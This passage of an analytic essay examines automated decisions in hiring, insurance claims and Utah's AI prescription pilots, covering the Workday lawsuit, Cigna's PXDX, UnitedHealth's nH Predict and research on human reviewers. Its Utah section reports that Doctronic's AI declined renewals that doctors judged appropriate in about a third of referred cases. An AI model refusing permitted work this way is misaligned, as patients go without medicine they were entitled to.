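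In their main example, a dancer who has trained since childhood to audition for the New York City Ballet is waiting her turn when she learns that the judges are going home and an advanced algorithm will assess film of the remaining dancers. She is heartbroken, partly because she knows how to reach a human audience but not a program. She also fears that a job won this way would be a hollow victory, because she wanted her dancing to move the judges, and a program would compare thousands of details about her with other people's.

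Her fear suggests a version of the argument about choice. An employer and an employee will spend years together, so each should choose the other for their own reasons. If an algorithm selects the dancer, the ballet company hires her without anyone there having decided they wanted her.

This complaint mostly doesn't apply to the AI interviewer in the Philippines, because a recruiter listened to the recording or read the transcript before deciding. But two results suggest that something was lost. When the AI conducted the interview, recruiters gave a little less weight to their own assessment of it and a little more to the language test score. Applicants also asked fewer questions in the AI's interviews. Perhaps the AI had left less to clarify, but applicants may also have learned less about an employer they were supposed to be choosing.

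The complaint about artificial values is harder to sustain here, because the human recruiters had them too. Their employer told them to look for customer service experience, good English, a low risk of leaving and realistic salary expectations, and to rate each interview from one to three. If it is wrong to judge applicants by clear criteria that somebody else supplied, much ordinary recruitment was wrong long before it was automated. The complaint also applies less well to language models than to the scoring systems of 2021. Nobody can state exactly how a language model weighs one quality against another, so its criteria may be as opaque as a ballet judge's. That weakens the complaint about false clarity but makes the system harder to explain.

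Fritts and Cabrera say that the ballet differs from ordinary jobs only in degree. But that difference matters a great deal. A dancer's job is to move an audience, so judges who are moved have learned something that the film data may not contain. A call centre mainly needs to know whether someone speaks English well and can work nights, and few people would call it a hollow victory to get the job by showing that they meet those requirements.

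Fritts and Cabrera also accept that the human element has a drawback. Judges might not be moved by an identical performance if they had recently had a bad experience with someone who looked like the dancer. The capacity to be moved by people also allows prejudice to influence decisions, and the lower rate of reported gender discrimination in the AI's interviews is consistent with that worry. Fritts and Cabrera would settle the trade-off case by case, and suggest that employers might limit algorithms to the screening stage. This suggestion fits poorly with their own observation that most of the people affected by hiring algorithms are applicants, few of whom get the job, because a screening algorithm can reject an applicant before any human has read what she wrote.

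### Whether people think algorithms lose context

In an influential set of experiments from before conversational AI, *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) found that replacing biased humans with algorithms made personnel decisions seem less fair. People expected the algorithms to miss what matters about them.

In one experiment, 199 online workers read that a company was promoting or laying off half its staff, and that either managers or an algorithm had chosen which half. They rated the fairness of the managers' process 4.92 on a seven-point scale and the algorithm's 4.21. They believed the algorithm used more factors than the managers did but took less account of qualities such as leadership and attitude.

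A larger experiment asked 1,654 employees of a private university to rate the fairness of a proposed personnel process. They rated it slightly fairer when a human resources team applied it than when an algorithm did (3.52 against 3.35). The gap was wider between a process that looked at leadership and potential (3.58) and one that looked at things like hours worked (3.30), regardless of whether a team or an algorithm applied it. Some of the dislike of algorithms therefore seems to be dislike of being reduced to numbers, and human managers can do that to people too.

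Newman and colleagues then tested ways to make algorithmic decisions seem fairer. In one experiment, 189 people considered how a company set bonuses. They thought it less fair for an algorithm to decide, even if staff could adjust its figures by up to 10%, than for staff to decide with the option of consulting an algorithm. In another, 197 students read about a performance review in which employees could record a video to put their sales figures in context. They still rated the review less fair if an algorithm rather than a manager would assess the video (3.87 against 4.35), and expected the algorithm to overlook how the facts were related. In the last experiment, 213 students prepared real five-minute video interviews to be scored by either professionals or an algorithm, and were given more or less detail about what would count. Newman and colleagues conclude that all five of their experiments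 support their view that people see algorithms as less fair.

These findings reflect what people assumed around 2020, when few of them had ever had a sensible conversation with a machine. An algorithm of that time might well have scored the employee's facial expression without interpreting her explanation, whereas a current language model can summarise the explanation and relate it to her sales figures. The Philippine applicants rated AI and human interviews as equally fair, which is compatible with the earlier findings because a human made the decision in their case, as Newman's participants also preferred. Their ratings therefore do not necessarily show that attitudes have changed.

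### Systems that score and reject

Many employers give software more power than PSG gave Anna. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes asynchronous interviews, in which applicants submit answers through an online platform without speaking to an interviewer, and notes that AI is now widely used to assess the answers. An applicant may therefore talk for half an hour without any person hearing her.

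A system that scores people needs more understanding than one that only asks questions, because it has to separate what is relevant from what merely sounds good. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that a fluent conversation can still reward a communication style unrelated to the job. Consistency is another problem. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compared ordinary one-step AI screening of CVs with a procedure in which one AI agent represented the candidate and another the employer. The two procedures passed similar numbers of applications but differed on which ones. Some selections also changed when the researchers reran the same procedure. If an applicant failed on one run but would have passed on the next, the failure can hardly have been due to anything about her.

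Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers eight times each which of two hiring systems they would rather face. The systems varied at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human assessment from the outset or an independent bias audit. People were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human was involved in the decision, about the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. An appeal added 16 points and a bias audit 7.

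Job seekers valued an appeal equally at every error rate. If they had wanted it only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when mistakes were common. They may have seen an appeal as a sign of respect, but they may also have doubted that a company with such error-prone software would handle appeals well.

People liked having a human decide every case only slightly more than having a human choose among applicants the AI had already passed. Under the second system, no person ever considers the applicants the AI rejects, so the wish for a human is not clearly a wish for understanding either. These were hypothetical choices by members of an online panel, so they are evidence of what people accept but do not show what employers owe applicants.

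### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known legal challenge to automated hiring is against Workday, whose software employers use to process job applications. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him.

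Mobley was not seeking a job at Workday itself, so the case also tests who is responsible when an employer hands part of its hiring to a supplier. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the suit proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

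The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse and to break up the existing age collective. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says that the disputed features came from two different companies, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the members of the collective. If it succeeds, the 15,000 will have to sue one by one. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminated.

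Workday's defence resembles SCHUFA's argument that the banks made the decisions, and it leaves a similar gap in responsibility. Connecticut has closed part of the gap. Mills reports that since October 2026 state law has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

None of the claims depends on what the software understood. American discrimination law can forbid a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even unintentionally, unless the practice is suitably related to the job. If a program grasped every detail of Mobley's career and rejected him for his age, the rejection would be as unlawful as one by a crude keyword filter with the same effect. A filter that understood nothing could be lawful if it tested relevant skills and treated the groups alike. Better comprehension might make discrimination easier, because a model can work out an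 applicant's age from details in a CV, such as the software she learned first or the year she left school. Mobley could also lose in court and still have a fair complaint that nobody read his applications, but the law he is suing under does not address it.

### What employers owe applicants

A private employer probably does not owe applicants understanding at all. Recruiters with hundreds of CVs for one vacancy skim them, and may stop reading once they have enough good candidates. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of executives agreed that qualified people get screened out because their CVs do not match the job description exactly. PSG's own process eliminated some online applicants before any interview, using a score for how much detail they had entered in a form. If being passed over without being understood were a serious wrong, almost everyone who has looked for work would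 have been wronged many times, mostly by people.

Common practice can be wrong. Fritts and Cabrera reject the economist Milton Friedman's view that executives' only duty is to carry out the shareholders' wishes, which usually means making as much money as possible within society's basic rules. They hold that companies also have obligations to everyone their actions affect, including applicants. But these obligations seem to require treating people decently more than understanding them. A café owner who hires the first suitable person to walk in does not wrong the people who come later, though she knows nothing about them, but she would wrong them if she let them fill in long forms for a job that was already taken.

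An employer that asks an applicant for a half-hour automated video interview leads her to believe that what she says will count. If the software scores only her vocabulary, she has grounds to complain that the employer misled her and wasted her effort. A system that could use the content of her answers would remove that complaint, as would a short form that asked only for the information the employer intended to consider.

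A state agency is in a different position from an employer. The widow who applied for help with her rent was either legally entitled to it or not, so officials had to decide her claim on the legal grounds and be able to justify the result. Even the best candidate has no comparable right to a particular job. An applicant can also try another company, whereas the widow cannot take her claim to a rival government. And an agency exercises power on behalf of the public, including the widow, while an employer is mostly choosing whom to work with, using its own money. In Stone and Mittelstadt's terms, an employer may be entitled to choose its staff without showing that it understands them.

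An employer may hire on a hunch, but it may not discriminate, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies to companies as well as governments, as Uber's fine shows. New York City demands much less than the EU. Its law requires a bias audit of covered hiring tools and a notice telling applicants how to request an alternative process, but Wang and colleagues point out that employers do not have to offer an alternative.

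### One system for many employers

The employer's freedom is easier to defend when a rejected applicant can go elsewhere, but applicants can lose that option when employers use the same software. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its products.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If all ten use one system that always gives her the same result, the chance is 30%. Qualified applicants receive an average of three wrongful rejections in both cases, but with the shared system, three in ten are rejected by every employer and the rest are never wrongly rejected.

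The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that arbitrary hiring algorithms become a moral problem when they are used across a whole job market. One employer's odd criterion is a nuisance, but the same criterion everywhere can close off most of someone's opportunities. An applicant cannot avoid that kind of power, so whoever holds it owes her more of what a state would owe, including a justification and a way to contest the result.

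Workday's answer is that customers configure its features differently. If that is true in practice, it is a good answer, because ten employers with different settings may reject different people. The erratic results in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* would also protect people from being rejected everywhere, since someone who fails on one run may pass on another, but they would make each decision partly a matter of chance.

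Machine understanding matters more when many employers share an interview system than when only one uses it. Human recruiters misread applicants too, but usually in different ways from one another, so a woman whose years of caring for a parent look like idleness to one recruiter may impress the next. A shared system that cannot make sense of those years will count them against her at every employer that uses it. A system that understood careers better would help her, but it would not help a man whom it understood correctly and ranked just below the cutoff, because every employer using it with the same settings would rank him there too. He would need employers that looked for different things, or someone at one of them with the authority to accept him despite his ranking.

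## Medical decisions: insurance denials and AI prescriptions

American health insurers already employ people with the authority to overrule software. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds, and insurers hire doctors, called medical directors, to do this. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that medical directors at Cigna, which covers or runs health plans for 18 million people, were signing these denials without opening the patients' files.

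### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna's system is called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It uses a list of tests and treatments, with the illnesses for which Cigna will pay for each one. Software checks every claim in the system against the list. If the diagnosis doesn't match, the claim goes into a batch for refusal, and a medical director signs the whole batch electronically. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off on 50 claims.

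Company records showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in two months.

Dopke's signature was on the letter to Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test because of persistent bone pain. The test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna told him it had not been medically necessary. Van Terheyden, a doctor himself, objected that the decision came from "someone with no knowledge of me". He was complaining about the doctor who had signed his letter, though people often make the same complaint about machines.

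When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. This doctor had apparently checked the records but overlooked the purpose of a diagnostic test, which is to find out whether someone has a condition not yet documented. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found it justified and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It also said these reviews take place after treatment, so they never deny anyone care.

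The first part of that reply is hard to reconcile with Cigna's own documents. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system. It added the test to the list after its staff estimated that doing so would let it refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The point about timing is stronger, since van Terheyden did get his test, but a patient who has had to pay one unexpected bill may decline the next test.

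Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PXDX, explained that reviewing a small claim properly could cost more than paying it, so Cigna had paid many such claims. PXDX saved money by making them cheap to refuse. A program that could read a doctor's notes might have identified why van Terheyden needed the test, but Cigna could already have had somebody read the notes and had chosen a system in which nobody did.

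### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The two sides in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth disagree about whether software or clinicians made the coverage decisions. The software, nH Predict, from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that the software uses the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities to find similar people in a database of about six million patients. It then predicts a length of stay and a discharge date.

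Such a prediction can be accurate and still be a bad rule for stopping payment. Suppose half of the patients similar to one woman went home within 17 days and half needed longer. Seventeen days is then a reasonable forecast for her, but an insurer that stopped paying for all these patients on day 17 would cut off half of them too early. Somebody has to look at how she is recovering to know which half she is in.

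The plaintiffs are patients and the families or estates of patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the government's health insurance for older people. One patient, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of physical therapy although he still needed care, and his family paid for it until he died about a year later. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override doctors, and that employees who departed from its predictions risked discipline. STAT reported that managers wanted stays to be within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%, which is about four hours for a 17-day stay.

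The complaint also claims that the tool is wrong 90% of the time, because about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appeal are reversed. The figure doesn't support that claim, because very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have unusually strong cases. A high reversal rate shows that many of the appealed refusals were wrong, but not how many of the others were.

UnitedHealth answers that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company describes the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need, and says its medical directors decide what to cover using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

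In 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). Chipman and Graham explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026) that the plan documents stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs therefore need not prove that nH Predict misunderstood anyone. If a program made the decisions, UnitedHealth broke its promise even to patients whose discharge dates were right. In Stone and Mittelstadt's terms, the promise would be a condition on UnitedHealth's power to decide, though it would bind the company only because the company made it.

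ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI in handling claims. These include internal records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In its most recent ruling, a procedural one on 1 September 2026, the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the allegations and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc*, 2026). The court has not decided who or what made the coverage decisions.

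### AI prescriptions in Utah

In Utah, by contrast, patients can choose to have a machine handle a medical decision. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the relevant regulator can agree to relax a state rule for one company for up to a year, with possible extensions. Under such agreements, Doctronic is testing an AI system that renews existing prescriptions, and Nolla Health is testing one that issues new prescriptions for acne.

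The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose or schedule, then asks her what the medicine is for, whether it works, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes and whether her health has changed. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it can approve 30, 60 or 90 more days of the medicine. It cannot change the dose, start a new treatment or renew a controlled substance, and it refers complicated or worrying cases to a doctor.

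Nolla's app needs to do more, because no doctor has already chosen the treatment. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the app photographs the patient's face, asks for a medical history and calculates a severity score. It may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* list the patients the app must block or refer to a doctor, including those who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

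Both systems need understanding only in the modest sense of using information correctly. Neither has to appreciate what acne or a chronic illness means to the patient. A dermatologist might notice that a teenage patient has stopped going out, but Nolla's patients are adults who have asked for a skin treatment, and many may want nothing more.

### How doctors' review is reduced in stages

For Nolla's first 100 patients, two doctors must independently approve every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, doctors review a sample of at least 10% each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or a referral. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious harm to patients, and the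 state's written approval (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*).

Doctronic's original agreement required a doctor's advance approval for the first 250 patients, review of every decision afterward for the next 1,000, and then monthly review of 5–10% of renewals. The state has since tightened the first step by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before the AI can prescribe from that group without prior approval, so a good record with allergy tablets can't qualify the system to renew heart medicines. Legion Health, which is testing AI renewals of psychiatric medicines, must reach more than 98% agreement in its first stage and more than 99% in its second, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

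Small trials reveal common mistakes but often miss rare ones. If none of 500 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one patient in 170, by the usual 95% standard. Checking only a sample of prescriptions then makes rare mistakes even harder to find. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions and ten contain a dangerous error, a doctor who checks a random 100 has about a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be less so for blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list.

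The first results come from Doctronic, whose pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewal for 720, and the doctor would approve about 655 of those and question about 65.

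Doctronic also reports a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first or a second doctor approved it. But the second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

The AI declined to renew the other 28% of requests, which went to doctors. The doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of these. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, describes this overcaution as good. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Both positions are reasonable, since going without medicine can harm patients, as can taking the wrong one, but Doctronic has a commercial interest in approving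 more requests.

### A doctor's name on the prescription

Every prescription in the Utah pilots carries the name of a licensed doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents this as a guarantee that a practitioner is accountable for each order. That guarantee looks weaker under Doctronic's agreement, in which the state's licensing division promises not to take action under specified conduct rules against a doctor who relies on the AI solely by being the named prescriber and never deals with the patient directly.

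In the later stages, a doctor's name may be on a prescription for a patient she has never heard of, much as Dopke's was on van Terheyden's letter. The difference is that Utah tells patients that an AI is doing the work and preserves their right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers the acne pilot, also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. These protections make someone accountable for a mistake, but they do not ensure that anyone thought about the patient beforehand.

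In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if needed, and check for side effects and interactions. Otherwise, it said, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

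Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is right, the board was comparing the AI with what doctors are supposed to do, and some patients would get more questions from the AI than they now get from their doctor. Those questions may still not be enough, because a doctor who has known a patient for years may remember a reaction the patient has forgotten. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the system should need access to patients' medical records, and compared this with the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. The state has since said that it is improving the requirements on records and continuity of care.

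It has also set up a joint working group with the board. In October it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

### Laws that reserve denials to clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, takes the opposite approach for insurers. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional, not software, may deny, delay or modify care as medically unnecessary, and only after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers may still use software in their reviews, but not software that relies solely on data about groups, so the law requires individualised judgment.

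Medicare Advantage plans are mostly subject to federal rules instead. In 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told them they could use algorithms to help make coverage decisions, but had to base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. For example, it said that an algorithm's prediction of how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital could not by itself justify ending coverage.

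These laws are strict about refusals but not approvals. If every legitimate medical decision required understanding the patient, they should be strict about both. They make more sense as protection against insurers, who gain when they refuse. Utah's rules for AI prescribing follow the same logic, but the danger is in approvals. An insurer's mistaken approval costs it money, but a prescribing app's can injure the patient, so Utah has doctors check what the AI approves.

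Even when the law allows only doctors to deny coverage, they may sign denials without reviewing them. Many states already required medical review when Cigna introduced PXDX, which the company used for over a decade. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would have trouble complying with state law. Arizona has since adopted a more specific rule, which took effect in July 2026 and requires a medical director to review each medical denial individually, exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Regulators could check compliance by requesting records like those ProPublica obtained, which showed how long doctors spent on denials.

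The federal government is meanwhile extending automated review to traditional Medicare. Its WISeR pilot (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and was planned to last six years. Traditional Medicare had required prior approval for few services. The pilot extends it to treatments the government considers prone to waste or abuse, such as skin substitutes and some nerve-stimulation implants. Private companies use AI to assess the requests. If a provider does not ask for approval in advance, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

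WISeR requires a clinician to make any decision to refuse coverage, so it formally meets the demand for a human decision-maker. But the companies that conduct the reviews earn a share of the spending they prevent. The government says it adjusts the payments for quality and audits the decisions, which should discourage careless refusals. A fixed fee per review would discourage them more directly, because the companies would earn nothing extra by refusing.

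### Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Even a conscientious reviewer may not notice when software is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are generally unable to perform the oversight expected of them. The policies therefore give a false sense of security. They also let agencies and vendors deploy faulty systems and then blame the person overseeing them. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the algorithm's use.

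Later experiments mostly support his view of reviewers. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice, but they didn't have to follow it. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the doctors who got error-free advice.

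Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate because the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The overall improvement is more favourable to human review than Green's account might suggest, but it does not help patients whose correct diagnoses are changed because of wrong advice.

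The way reviewers work also affects how many errors they catch. In an experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an image-labelling task. Those who had to correct any error they flagged, which took extra effort, accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. The participants were not doctors, but the finding about extra effort is relevant to any office where reviewers can agree with one click but must write a report to disagree. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had handled.

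A different arrangement, in which the AI checks clinicians' work, has produced better results. In 2025, Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a study of almost 40,000 patient visits. The AI ran in the background while clinicians wrote their notes and alerted them to possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, but the finding has a plausible explanation. The clinicians had examined the patients and formed a view before they saw any alert.

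This research makes the agreement rates Utah relies on harder to interpret. If a doctor sees the AI's recommendation before making up her mind, 95% agreement may mean that the AI is right or that she is deferring to it. Doctronic's reviewers evidently did not always defer, since they questioned 9% of its renewals and almost a third of its refusals. The state could find out how much reviewers defer by having some of them decide before they see the AI's answer, or by planting a few known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

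A doctor who signs after 1.2 seconds cannot understand the patient, whatever her training, and European regulators would not count her involvement as meaningful under Article 22 of the GDPR. Even a doctor who reads the file and understands the patient fairly well may fail to protect the patient if she follows a wrong recommendation. A human's involvement therefore provides very little assurance until somebody has checked what that human does.

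### Consent and its limits

Van Terheyden had his insurance through his employer and had never heard of PXDX when he received his bill. If the lawyers for members of UnitedHealth's plans are right, those members had agreed to have clinicians make decisions that a program made instead. Patients in the Utah pilots must acknowledge that they are dealing with an AI before they can use it, and they can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason. If legitimacy can come from consent, the AI's decisions in Utah have a stronger claim to it than the decisions of Cigna's doctors.

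A patient can reasonably prefer to get a prescription from an AI. She may want her blood pressure tablets at midnight, or not want to discuss her acne with a stranger. A critic who says the AI offends her dignity because it doesn't understand her has to explain why her own view counts for so little.

Consent is weaker when the alternatives are poor. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A patient who would otherwise wait for weeks may accept the AI without preferring it. That doesn't justify banning the service, which would leave her worse off, but it does mean that heavy use isn't proof that people like it. She also needs to know what she is agreeing to. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*,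 reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence yet of benefits.

A patient also cannot consent on behalf of others. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that they hope to move on to new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, in low-risk cases. Overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, which can infect people who never used the app. Nolla's list already includes an antibiotic, clindamycin, as a skin treatment.

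### Reversibility and conflicts of interest

Utah's policy office is sensibly less willing to pilot a system when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. A patient whose acne cream irritates her skin can usually stop using it. But if an insurer wrongly refuses to cover an old man's rehabilitation, it can repay his family's money later but can't give him back the weeks in which he might have learned to walk again.

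Cigna expected few patients to appeal its refusals, even though these look easy to reverse because the patient has already had the test and only money is at stake. Former executives stressed that patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% would, or 15,000 of 300,000 people. If even one in ten of the others had a good case, 28,500 people would have been left with bills that Cigna should have paid. PBS reported that, across a larger set of insurers, people appealed only about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials in 2021. Van Terheyden succeeded, but he was a doctor and it took him two appeals.

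Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the chair of a congressional committee, later wrote to Cigna about a different kind of refusal, the denial of approval before treatment. ProPublica reports that about 80% of those refusals were reversed when patients appealed. McMorris Rodgers argued that if PXDX refusals were similar, policyholders were paying for care that their insurance should have covered. The comparison is uncertain for the same reason as the 90% figure in the UnitedHealth case, but Cigna could have tested it by reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody had appealed.

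Conflicts of interest help explain why organisations do not run such checks unprompted. An insurer keeps the money when a patient gives up on a claim. A prescribing app earns more from patients it approves, and Nolla charges them from $4.99 a month. Doctors have a conflict too, because they earn money from the appointments an AI would replace, but this doesn't make the medical board's clinical worries wrong.

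Better machine understanding would not remove these incentives. A system that understood van Terheyden's symptoms could have recommended that Cigna pay his claim. It could also have identified which patients were too ill, busy or discouraged to appeal, and Cigna's managers would have decided which of these tasks to use it for.

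## A judge that reaches the right verdict without grasping the reasons

Cigna profited when its software denied a claim, and some of the denials were wrong. Some philosophers would object to a machine's decision even if it were correct and nobody profited from it. They have developed this objection most fully for courts, because people expect a judge to rule for good reasons as well as reach the right result.

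### The Martian and the syntax monster

Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), imagines a court that must decide whether Tom should pay Chris ten shillings. In his first scenario the universe is deterministic, so its physical state at one moment fixes everything that happens later. A Martian who knows all of physics could predict which ink marks the court's printer would produce if a human judge heard the case. People give the Martian the judge's job, and he issues the ruling the human judge would have written.

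In the second scenario, statistical patterns in existing texts determine every text that anyone will write. A "syntax monster" studies the parties' documents and earlier writings, giving extra weight to the judge's own. It predicts her ruling word for word, and it too replaces her.

Both creatures produce the same ruling a human judge would have produced, including the paragraphs that look like reasons. Then Tom asks why he has to pay. The Martian's honest answer would be that, given how certain particles were arranged, a judgment against Tom would have come out of the printer. The monster's honest answer would be that some patterns of letters occur with a certain regularity in certain documents. Tom wanted to know what he had done to owe the money, such as borrowing it and promising to return it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and leave without paying.

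Other jobs would not raise this problem. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because her forecasts already rest on causes and correlations. A newspaper editor could even print the monster's prediction of what a critic would write about a novel. A ruling is different because it tells Tom what he must do, and he can fairly ask for a reason.

The argument can be set out as follows.

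1. Judges should base their rulings at least partly on normative reasons.
2. AI systems base their outputs only on correlations, and perhaps on causal inferences.
3. Correlations and causes are not normative reasons.
4. So AI systems should not do the work of judges, even if nobody could tell their rulings from human ones.

The first premise sets a low standard. A judge who mechanically applies a rule meets it, even if the rule is pointless or corrupt, because "there is a rule that says so" is at least an attempt to justify the ruling. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that even a tyrant's whim would meet the standard.

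The program that compares the widow's savings with the limit seems to meet a standard this low, because it applies a rule. It was never trained on past rulings and doesn't predict anyone's behaviour. Alternatively, it may be like a breathalyser, which Ebrahimi Afrouzi exempts because the law makes the demand and the device only supplies a fact. If the second premise is true, a language model that read her whole file and raised the question of what the savings limit is for would fail. So his objection would do little to help the widow, and it might rule out the system more likely to identify what her money was for.

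### Ebrahimi Afrouzi's answers to objections

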